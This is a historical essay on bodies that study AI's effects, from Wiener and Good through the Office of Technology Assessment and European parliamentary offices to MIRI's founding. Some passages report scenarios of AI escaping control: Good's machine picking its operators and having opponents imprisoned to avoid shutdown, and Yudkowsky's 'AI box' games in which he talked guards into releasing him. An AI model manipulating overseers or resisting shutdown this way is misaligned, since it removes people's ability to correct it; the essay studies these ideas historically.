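# Research institutes and expert communities for studying machine intelligence: how they were founded and what they have studied

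## What these institutes are and who first asked for them

Research institutes and expert communities for studying machine intelligence are organisations and networks that examine what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to people and societies, and whether its makers can keep it safe. Dozens have appeared since 2000. Some are charities with a handful of staff, some are government units that test AI systems, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel. Nearly all can only advise, so a company or minister who dislikes their conclusions can usually ignore them. Their influence therefore depends a good deal on how they get money, access to the systems they study, independence and the attention of decision-makers.

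"Studying machine intelligence" can also mean trying to build it, which was long the ordinary sense of the phrase. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had become Reader in Surgical Science at the University of Edinburgh, started a small research group in a flat there in 1963. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Michie was mainly interested in design principles for intelligent robots. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes some of the results. MENACE learned to play noughts and crosses, and its first version was made of matchboxes, one for each state of the game, because the group lacked access to a digital computer. Freddy II, a robot of the 1970s, picked wooden parts out of a heap and assembled toy models from them. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*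 (1973), Michie described the scientific goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes wherever they occur.

A group that builds intelligent machines succeeds when the machine works. People who study the consequences have to figure out how a working machine would affect everyone else, often before one exists. The two jobs require different skills and different funders, though in the early years the same few people thought about both.

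### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses as evidence a draughts program that could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that machines can go beyond some of the limitations of their designers, and that this makes them dangerous as well as useful.

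Wiener argued that people can perhaps eventually understand anything a machine does, but if understanding takes longer than the machine's action, their criticism comes after the damage. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. An off switch does not help an operator who does not know in time that it needs pressing. Wiener's examples include a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner, and a machine that learns to conduct nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules even as the country is destroyed.

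Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to advance at the same pace as their performance. That is a large programme of work, and he did not say in the article who should do it. He did explain that a lone scientist is badly placed to do it, because fifty years in the development of science are like a day in one person's life, and a researcher can see only a small part of where the work leads. This is part of an argument for a permanent institution, but Wiener did not propose one and instead asked scientists to use their imagination.

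I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Michie and Alan Turing during the war, came to the idea of an institution in stages. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962) describes the first hard step as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for slightly more, a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good wanted only one such machine to exist in the end, under United Nations control, because rival machines might come into conflict. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

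*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the version of the argument that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

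The inference holds only if machine intelligence has no low ceiling. Good had considered the possibility of a ceiling in 1962 and thought it "odds on" that none existed, but he did not prove it. The proviso about docility matters more to the history of institutes because it covers almost everything that later researchers would call AI safety, though Good gave it only a subordinate clause. The same paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early.

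Five years later, the emphasis had shifted. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good (1970) argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine is small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it is not too early to think about them. Good hoped that by 1980 "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed", and added that "an association for considering it should be started". lukeprog (2012) reproduces this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. In the paper's abstract, Good is a little bolder and refers to an association for "dealing with the dangers".

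Good also explained why common-sense precautions, such as the proposal to stand ready to cut the machine's power, would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

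Nobody started the association. The nearest thing to it, an American charity called the Singularity Institute, dates from 2000.

### A meeting on Lake Como

In June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence research. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Michie had spent almost two years arranging the event with the Rockefeller Foundation, which owned the villa and paid for the gathering. The readings included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine but not Wiener's article.

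Everyone on the panel came from machine intelligence or related industries except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Even so, they drew up a good list of risks, including the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, the transfer of decisions from people to machines, tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. Michie reported some countermeasures in *Nature* the following year, among them auditing procedures for computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. The group then signed a conclusion that social consequences were becoming more important and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy,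 one of the founders of AI, thought it was "too early to speculate".

Michie also polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie acknowledged that these were subjective opinions, and nobody had a better basis for a forecast. Despite these answers, the field created no body to study the risk.

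Powell argues that the claim that it was "too early" was disingenuous, and that threats to funding helped motivate it. There is evidence for this. The Science Research Council, which funded the Edinburgh work, had commissioned a review of AI from the mathematician James Lighthill, and Michie knew before he settled the final agenda that the review would be hostile. During the two years of planning, the word "responsibility" in the meeting's title was changed to "implications", and benefits were added to the programme alongside threats.

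The timing fits, but I think money explains only part of it. Balfour, who had no research grant to lose, also doubted that the time was right. Michie was the one who kept trying, despite having a great deal to lose. He requested £4,000 for a two-year study and then planned another conference, in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976. None took place, because he could not secure the funds or the participants.

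Others ran single studies. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. They asked when various hypothetical AI products would reach the prototype stage and the market, and whether their applications were desirable. Such a survey can be useful, but no staff remains afterward to notice when the answers go out of date.

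### Too early, then too late

McCarthy's objection is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped to found Michie's department, had already given a good example in a paper that Michie used to win support for the Como meeting. In Powell's account, horse-drawn buses led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. A town could have planned for drainage when the first buses ran, but nobody was likely to connect buses with disease then. By the time the illness made the connection clear, the houses had already been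 built.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem and preferred decisions that people could easily reverse. Good's 1970 argument applies here. If the first serious mistake with an ultraintelligent machine might be irreversible, then waiting until the effects are known is the riskier choice, and somebody should start work while the evidence is still poor. But much of this early work will concern machines that never arrive in the form expected, and Good's own predicted date for an ultraintelligent machine, 1978, passed without one.

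One established way of working on the dilemma is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects for people who must decide about it. Most importantly, an assessor works for a client, setting out the options and leaving the choice to the client. The United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment for itself in 1972, the year of the Como meeting. Michie's panel had a host and a funder, but no decision-maker was waiting for its answer.

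Expert communities can also have influence without a formal client. An expert community is a network of specialists with shared methods and concerns whose judgement policymakers draw on. Political scientists call it an "epistemic community", and the standard account is Peter Haas's 1992 article in *International Organization*. In Haas's account, the members share values, beliefs about causes, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Governments turn to them when an issue is technical and uncertain, and the experts then help define the problem. The Como group shared much of this outlook but lacked the policy aim. It also illustrates a persistent weakness of such networks, which is that people who agree on methods tend to invite each other. AI now has at least two overlapping communities of this kind. AI safety focuses on accidents, misuse and loss of control, and AI ethics focuses on discrimination,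 labour, surveillance and corporate power.

Field-building is deliberate work to create a research field through grants, conferences, training and new organisations. Michie attempted it, though he didn't use the term. His attempt included the failed conferences and a proposal for an Edinburgh undergraduate course with a part on the social aspects of AI. He lacked a patron willing to fund the work for years before it produced much.

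### Kinds of body, and what to ask of them

The organisations that eventually appeared take several forms. A parliamentary office works for legislators, who vote on its budget. A charity can choose its own subject if donors will fund it. A university institute gains academic standing from its host and must follow its rules. A professional panel temporarily brings researchers together to give a collective opinion on their own field. A company unit works most closely with the newest systems, but its employer can decide what it publishes. An independent tester examines AI models from outside the company that made them, usually with that company's permission. A government institute does research or testing with public money and answers to ministers or officials. An international panel gathers existing evidence for many governments.

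Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who asked for the body, and who paid?
2. What did it study?
3. What evidence could it reach?
4. Who could silence or close it?
5. What became of its findings?

Hardly anyone worried about the third question in 1972, when researchers were discussing their own published work and machines that did not yet exist. It becomes pressing once companies own the most capable systems and can refuse to let outsiders examine them.

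The fourth question has an early answer from Edinburgh, even though Michie's group built machines. According to Howe, the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's review after hearing of quarrels among the senior staff. The 1973 report was highly critical of basic research in robotics and language processing, and British academics lost confidence in the field. Williams and colleagues record that by 1979 Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence was down to four academic staff, though the council had not forbidden anything.

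As for the fifth, Michie described the Como discussions in a few paragraphs in *Nature*. The fuller outline, which included a list of risks, was archived without being published, and Powell wrote its history about fifty years later.

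## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Members of the US Congress had wanted something like the Office of Technology Assessment for about ten years before they voted to create it in October 1972. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Congress had no equivalent of the president's scientific advisers. In the 1972 House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts.

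These complaints appear in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The history also records an objection from the same years that two existing agencies could do the job, perhaps for less money. These were the research service itself and the General Accounting Office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. Congress created the office in 1972 despite this objection, but the objection prevailed when Congress closed the office in 1995.

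### How the office worked

The governing board had twelve voting members, six from each chamber, and each party held half the seats regardless of election results. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director and could dismiss them before their term ended. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress could not order one.

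The law required executive departments to give the office information and let the board issue subpoenas. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office never used the subpoena power. When an agency was reluctant to share data, the staff turned to board members, many of whom chaired committees that could issue subpoenas. The law also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so the staff had to judge technologies from documents, surveys, interviews and other people's experiments.

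For each assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment's staff recruited a panel of specialists and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel for *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), a study of robots and other programmable machinery, had 24 members, including executives from IBM, Lockheed and Deere, officials of the United Auto Workers and the machinists' union, several academics and a Wall Street analyst. The staff then held workshops, hired contractors and commissioned 18 case studies of workplaces and training programmes. Outside reviewers commented on the text before publication. The office took sole responsibility for the report and panel members did not have to endorse it, so a union official and a robot manufacturer could both contribute without having to agree.

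The office's first assessment included recommendations. Blair thinks the staff soon recognised this as a mistake. Later assessments instead set out several options with the likely consequences of each. Contractors wrote some of the early reports, but these were too technical for committee staff to absorb, so the office's own employees took over the drafting. They also condensed each report into a one-page summary, known in the office as "Senator-sized".

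Congress gave the office $2 million in its first budget, for 1974, and $21.3 million in its last full one, for 1995. Adjusted for inflation, its budget peaked in 1992. For most of its last decade, the law capped its permanent staff at 143, and contractors and temporary staff did much of the remaining work. The office produced about 750 documents, counting background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

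Russell Peterson, the second director, wanted the office to look further ahead and drew up a list of priorities. In Blair's account, the committee chairs on the board resisted because they saw that this work would compete with their own requests for the same limited staff. Peterson's successor, Jack Gibbons, settled for a mixture of the two. A good director could nudge the committees, but the office mostly worked on what already worried them, even though Congress had created it to give early warning.

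### One study, from request to statute

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs and a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee requested the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985). They wanted to know what had changed since the federal wiretap law of 1968, when surveillance mostly meant telephone taps and hidden microphones.

Theodore Lowi, a political scientist, chaired a panel of 20 that included a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, retired computer executives and the director of Atlanta's public library. FBI and customs officials, defence lawyers and sociologists attended a workshop. The staff also sent a questionnaire to federal agencies, and 142 of their units answered. Of these, 35 were using electronic surveillance or planned to. Six listed monitoring or intercepting electronic mail, and four listed pattern recognition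 systems.

The questionnaire also found 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on 114 million people. The staff asked how complete and accurate the records were, but no operator supplied figures, usually because nobody had kept any. The survey left out the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency because the study was unclassified. Even with a legal right to information, the office got an incomplete picture, though a much better one than anyone outside government could have obtained.

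The staff identified five stages at which somebody could intercept electronic mail: at the sender's terminal, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, after printing, and in the files that the mail company kept for its own purposes. Existing law gave little or no protection at most of these stages. The options for Congress included doing nothing, which would leave the courts to deal with the uncertainty. Congress could instead give electronic mail the protection of first-class post at every stage, treat all telephone calls alike whether they travelled by wire or radio, or create a board to oversee government databases.

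A year later Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) quotes the study's conclusion that protection for electronic mail was weak, ambiguous or non-existent. The study gave evidence and authority to legislators who already wanted to act. According to the same Senate document, Senator Patrick Leahy had raised the question with the Justice Department in 1984, and he and Representative Robert Kastenmeier introduced matching bills in September 1985, a month before the study came out. Kastenmeier also chaired the subcommittee that had asked for the study. The subcommittee held hearings from September 1985 to March 1986, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986).

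Congress also adopted only some of the options OTA presented, which is roughly what one should expect when a client can pick the convenient ones. The act let the government obtain messages stored for more than 180 days without a search warrant, so old email had less protection than a letter. The act did not protect the radio part of cordless phone calls until it was amended in 1994, and Congress never created the data board.

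### What the office wrote about AI

The office's main treatment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a chapter in its 1985 report *Information Technology R&D*. Two House committees had asked about the health of American research after the break-up of the telephone monopoly and the rise of foreign competitors. AI was one of four case studies, alongside fibre optics, software engineering and computer architecture. Nobody had asked for an assessment of AI's effects on society, and the chapter covers them only briefly. It mentions the replacement of people in skilled work, reliance on automated systems that may fail, and effects on how people see themselves, and it raises the question of how much responsibility researchers bear for such results. As at Como, the experts at the AI workshop were people building or funding the technology, from places such as MIT, Bell Laboratories, the Defense Advanced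 Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and companies developing AI.

They were nevertheless quite sceptical. The chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* describes a field that had gone through several periods of optimism, each of which faded when methods that worked on small problems became impossibly slow on realistic ones. The fashionable product then was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds of if-then rules taken from interviews with a human specialist. The staff explained that such a system could rival the specialist only in a narrow domain that required no common sense, and that available computers could handle fewer than about 2,000 rules in reasonable time. A system built for one task was useless even in closely related fields.

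DARPA meanwhile planned to spend $600 million over five years on projects that included unmanned vehicles and an automated assistant for fighter pilots. The staff noted that, unlike the Moon landing, which had been mainly an engineering problem, this programme depended on scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. They feared expensive failures that would cast doubt on AI as a whole. Something close to this happened in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, many expert-system companies failed, and DARPA cut back its programme. The chapter repeats two market forecasts of sales between $2.5 billion and $8.5 billion by the early 1990s, but the staff warned in a footnote that the underlying figures used a very broad definition of AI.

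The office was less successful at predicting where progress would come from. The chapter focuses mainly on better ways of writing knowledge down as symbols and on computers designed to process them. It has almost nothing on training neural networks on large amounts of data, the approach that eventually worked and is behind modern AI. It calls machines with common sense and broad knowledge of the world "speculative", which was a fair description in 1985 but is of little use for judging AI in 2026. Readers in Congress would still have learned which promises to distrust for the next five years.

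In the three branches of AI with the best commercial prospects, about 60 academics at the top universities were producing some 30 doctorates a year, and half of the graduates went to industry. Only a few universities had equipment as good as that in company laboratories. The office's staff worried that researchers would stop working on basic questions and training students.

The 1984 automation study dealt more directly with social effects, because the committees concerned with labour had asked for it. The Office expected no massive change in national employment during the rest of the 1980s, but some damage in the metalworking regions around the Great Lakes and in the mid-Atlantic states. It thought factories without production workers would remain a remote possibility for at least 10 to 15 years. Both forecasts held up. American manufacturing employment stayed at around 17 or 18 million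 until 2000, then fell by roughly a third in ten years, for reasons including both imports and machines. The study had called the potential long-term effect on jobs "enormous" but had not tried to predict when it would come.

### Answering to scientists and politicians

The political scientist David Guston uses the office as an example of what he calls a boundary organisation. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) gives three conditions for such an organisation. It must produce things that both scientists and politicians can use for their own purposes. It must involve people from both sides, as well as professionals who mediate between them. It must also be accountable to each side separately, so that it fails if it loses the trust of either.

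The Office of Technology Assessment had reviewers and panels who could embarrass it over bad science, as well as a board that could do so over bad politics. Reports that laid out policy options were useful to both parties, since each could find its preferred policy there with the drawbacks included. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) explains that the staff stayed neutral to survive. They served many committees with rival chairs, so pleasing one client at another's expense could lose them the support they depended on. Blair gives an example from the late 1980s, when Congress was debating the Clean Air Act. Both sides of a committee asked the office's analysts to work out how particular provisions would affect a given state, and Senator Ted Stevens called the analysts "shared staff".

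Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, argued that the office sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, even though someone has to decide which effects count and how to frame the question. The surveillance study's framing, which weighs civil liberties against the interests of investigators, was one such choice. Sclove also thought the office had no good way to include the informed views of laypeople. One former employee called the charge that citizens had no part in its work "outrageous", but the participants were mostly representatives of organised groups. Fred Wood, who had directed the surveillance study, conceded that the mix of participants was sometimes not balanced enough.

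### The closure

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after campaigning on the Contract with America, which promised smaller government. Their leaders soon proposed to abolish the office. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written while the office was under threat, finds their arguments strikingly similar to the objections raised before 1972. The Senate Republican Policy Committee thought that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties.

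Ron Packard, who steered the budget bill through the House, gave duplication as the main reason for closing the office. He also said that the office had done a good job and had "good, solid professionals" who could do the same work elsewhere. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the GAO's people were auditors and accountants, and that the research service was busy answering members' questions. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had sat on the office's board since 1987, said that 58 per cent of the office's staff had doctorates, against 4 per cent at the GAO.

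Other agencies could have done the OTA's work, as Packard argued, but for years after it closed they mostly didn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress briefly made more requests of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and then returned to its earlier level. The GAO set up a small technology centre only in 2000 and published its first pilot assessment, on biometrics at the border, in 2002. By 2019 it had completed 16 assessments.

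The complaint about slowness is better founded. A full report could take 18 months or longer because the staff consulted widely and sent drafts out for review. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports too often arrived well after the decisions had been made. Defenders pointed out that the staff supplied briefings, testimony and memoranda in the meantime, and Blair adds that the National Academies may have been slower. But he also lists slowness among the reasons the office was closed.

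Accusations of bias went back at least to 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that the office's studies always suited Senator Edward Kennedy. The angriest dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence, wrote a critical background paper on it for the office in 1984. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality control in general but accused the staff of putting their wish to discredit the plan ahead of objective analysis. It also said that weapons specialists doubted the accuracy of Carter's paper. Gibbons asked three analysts to review Carter's paper, and they advised against withdrawing it, though Heritage regarded them as unsympathetic to missile defence. The office followed with two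 full reports, in 1985 and 1988, and Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who worked with the office, thinks Star Wars contributed to its closure. Blair thinks it was not the most significant factor, and the timing supports him. The office's budget kept growing under Reagan, even though Republicans controlled the Senate for six of his eight years. The office was in danger only after an election that brought in a new majority and replaced about a third of the members. The new members didn't know what the office was, and the committee leaders who had relied on it no longer ran the committees. The office cost only about one per cent of the legislative branch's budget, but closing it let the reformers say they had abolished a whole agency, which made it a better target for them than a cut of the same size elsewhere.

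Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, called the office a bureaucracy of mostly liberal Democrats and said that members could get advice directly from scientists. A congressman also suggested going directly to scientists at a hearing in 2005. California was then in a housing crisis, and Blair told him he really needed "a house inspector", someone independent who could judge the quality of all the information available.

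Amo Houghton, a Republican, made a last attempt to save the office by proposing to cut its budget by about a third and move the remaining staff into the research service. The House voted for a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would damage the research service. The final law dropped the transfer and closed the office. Congress provided $3.6 million for the closure but never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law but has no funding.

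In Guston's terms, the office kept its standing with scientists but lost its political support. Its board, divided equally between the parties, protected it well from partisan quarrels but much less from a new leadership that wanted to abolish it. In the office's last year, the House did not appoint its members of the board.

### The offices in Europe

By then several European parliaments had set up their own offices, partly on the American model. Most of these offices still operate. They differ from the original mainly in their smaller size and in who leads the analysis.

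Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with outside donations, and Parliament took over its funding a few years later. It usually publishes four-page briefings that summarise research and interviews with experts. These avoid the US office's timing problem but contain less original analysis. POST's briefings on AI include *Interpretable machine learning* (2020), about systems whose decisions people can understand, and *Policy implications of artificial intelligence* (2024), which covers uses, risks and proposals for regulation.

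The German parliament's office, TAB, dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract and employs the analysts, while members of parliament choose the topics. In 2023 TAB published a background paper by Steffen Albrecht on how ChatGPT and similar language models work and how they might affect education, research and public debate. Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts this paper among the first parliamentary studies of generative AI and notes that it came within about six months of ChatGPT's launch. This speed suggests that an assessment office need not take 18 months if its staff already know the subject when the request arrives.

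STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament, has commissioned studies from outside researchers since 1987. Its 2020 studies include *The ethics of artificial intelligence* and one by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor on how European data protection law applies to AI. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut, founded in 1986 with government money, writes for the public as well as for parliament. Its *Human rights in the robot age* (2017), written for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, proposed a right not to be measured, analysed or coached by machines and a right to meaningful contact with other people. The American office had stopped making such firm recommendations after its first report. The Rathenau Instituut later published a study of generative AI.

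The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the mid-1980s, went furthest in answering Sclove's complaint. In its consensus conferences, about 15 citizens without special knowledge spend two weekends learning about a technology and deciding what to ask about it, whereas in Washington staff and committee chairs set the questions. The citizens then question experts in public for a day or more, withdraw to write a joint statement, and present it to politicians and the press. The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology, and the Danish parliament afterwards excluded gene technology experiments on animals from a new research programme. On subjects close to AI, the board has run citizen workshops for the Human Brain Project, a European research programme, about possible military and security uses of brain research and the computing developed from it.

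A panel of 15 cannot represent a country statistically, and whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence. But the method brings out concerns that specialists and lobbyists may miss. It did not protect the board's funding, which the Danish government withdrew in 2011. Since 2012 the board has been an independent foundation that has to find its own projects. European offices are therefore not inherently secure. Those that lasted have cost little and kept support in several parties.

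### Attempts at revival

Since 2001, lawmakers have introduced bills or amendments to restore the office in nearly every Congress, according to *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which supports a revival. The office came closest to revival in 2019, when the House approved $6 million for it but the final budget left the money out. A bill that year to modernise the office had 51 co-sponsors in the House, one of them a Republican. The same proposal had 31 co-sponsors in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that, all Democrats.

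AI has become the main argument for reviving the office. Brookings' *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment* proposes a new office that would study algorithmic bias, safety and the effects of automation on workers. It would also make recommendations, which the old office avoided for good reason. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Congress lost partner in tech policy to its detriment* (2025), the law professor Ryan Calo values the old office for examining a technology before special interests had grown around it "like barnacles", which is the early stage in the Collingridge dilemma.

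On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked the appropriations subcommittee for $6 million to restart the office. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) lists some among them who had not previously taken a position, and reports that Senator Thom Tillis, the Republican sponsor of the last Senate bill, did not intend to sponsor another. The request failed, and Congress was still without the office in 2026. The $6 million would have paid for only a modest start. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and Zach Graves, who has argued for revival since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now need nearly $100 million.

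Opponents reply that the GAO already does the work, a stronger argument now than in 1995. In 2019 the GAO created a division for science and technology assessment, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. By September 2025 the division had published close to 40 assessments, along with two-page explainers, including one on AI agents. An April 2025 assessment of generative AI's energy and water use and its effects on people found that companies generally do not report the details of their consumption. The GAO has a right to government records, but it can't make a private company disclose its electricity use.

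Critics of relying on the GAO object that it has no bipartisan board to oversee each study. In a 2019 review, the National Academy of Public Administration reported concerns that analysts who also conduct audits would have too little time for assessments. Blair thinks the GAO's assessments lack the peer review and outside expertise that made the OTA's reports strong. Technology assessment also remains vulnerable to budget cuts, even within a large agency. In June 2025 the head of the GAO warned that a House budget proposal would force the agency to cut 63 per cent of its staff and curtail investment in science and technology. The budget that Congress passed that November kept the GAO's funding roughly level.

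Congress gets the rest of its advice on AI from many sources. The Congressional Research Service summarises what others have published. Federal agencies testify, and the government's centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department, so it answers to the president. Fellowship schemes such as TechCongress and Horizon place specialists in congressional offices, and Stanford University runs a yearly boot camp for staff. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network that takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

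The companies also brief members themselves. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million and Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying across all issues, including AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, the amount the 34 Democrats had requested for the office. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says that congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, approves of the fellowships but wonders why Congress borrows expertise from private funders when it could hire experts itself.

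## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from 2000

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, whose staff try to prevent AI from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first funding. They called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, after the singularity, a popular name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence.

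Good had wanted an association to deal with the dangers of such machines, but the founders of the Singularity Institute wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral, as Malo Bourgon, now the institute's chief executive, explains in MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky looked into the problem and decided that this was completely wrong. A machine can be very good at reaching its goals whatever they are, so greater intelligence does not make it more moral. Bourgon dates the institute's change of focus to about 2003.

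The change was more gradual than that date suggests, because for about three years the institute was trying to build AI and make it safe at the same time. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows that the institute's original stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and that in June 2001 Yudkowsky published a long text on how to design one. A month later the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for building AI, which it cancelled in 2003.

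Yudkowsky also tested the idea that people could keep a dangerous machine locked up. In the "AI box" games of 2002, he played the machine and tried to persuade a volunteer guard to let it out. Both volunteers that year did. He eventually played five games and won three, but he kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else could learn how he had won. A few games between acquaintances are weak evidence about a superhuman machine, but they count against the assumption that a human guard is enough.

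### LessWrong and the donors

In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. The book began as several years of blog posts, known as the Sequences, on probability, common errors of reasoning, morality and AI. The posts led to LessWrong, a discussion site founded in 2009, where readers argued about these subjects and wrote their own essays. The institute found staff and donors among these readers. Luke Muehlhauser, a frequent contributor, became executive director in 2011.

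This was an unusual way to build a research field. People arrived already knowing the institute's vocabulary and convinced that its problem mattered, so they needed less explanation. But it also narrowed the range of opinion, as happens in expert communities that choose their own members. A commenter on the 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. The commenter therefore considered their failure poor evidence that the problem was too hard.

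The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and an increasing share of its funding came from people who had made their money in technology. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a campaign that winter to match donations up to $100,000. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies. It then sold the summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and in January 2013 took its present name to mark a turn towards research.

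Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became a main funder of the field, had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective charity. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* nevertheless lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum first among its top contributors, who also include Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. According to Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, the institute's income peaked at $25.6 million in 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high.

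The institute paid its costs from that windfall for years. MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025* gives its 2024 income as $2.1 million, against spending of $6.5 million. Most of the income came from investments, and ordinary contributions were only $174,000. A legislature could close the Office of Technology Assessment with one vote, but MIRI's donors could have closed the institute only slowly, because a few of them had given so much in advance.

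### Friendly AI and Karnofsky's critique

"Friendly AI" meant a machine that would do good by human standards even after improving itself far beyond human ability. The argument for working on it began with a prediction that someone might build a vastly superhuman machine within 20 to 100 years. The machine would act to get the highest score from its utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. Since people value only a tiny part of what is possible, most utility functions would lead the machine to destroy things people care about. Researchers therefore had to work out a safe utility function before anybody switched the machine on. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, because no programmer could write a complete list of human values.

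Donors kept asking Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, for an opinion on the institute. He had already discussed it with Tallinn in 2011, in a conversation that GiveWell published. Tallinn wanted more research on practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving machine. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could judge the value of such tools so long before the machines existed.

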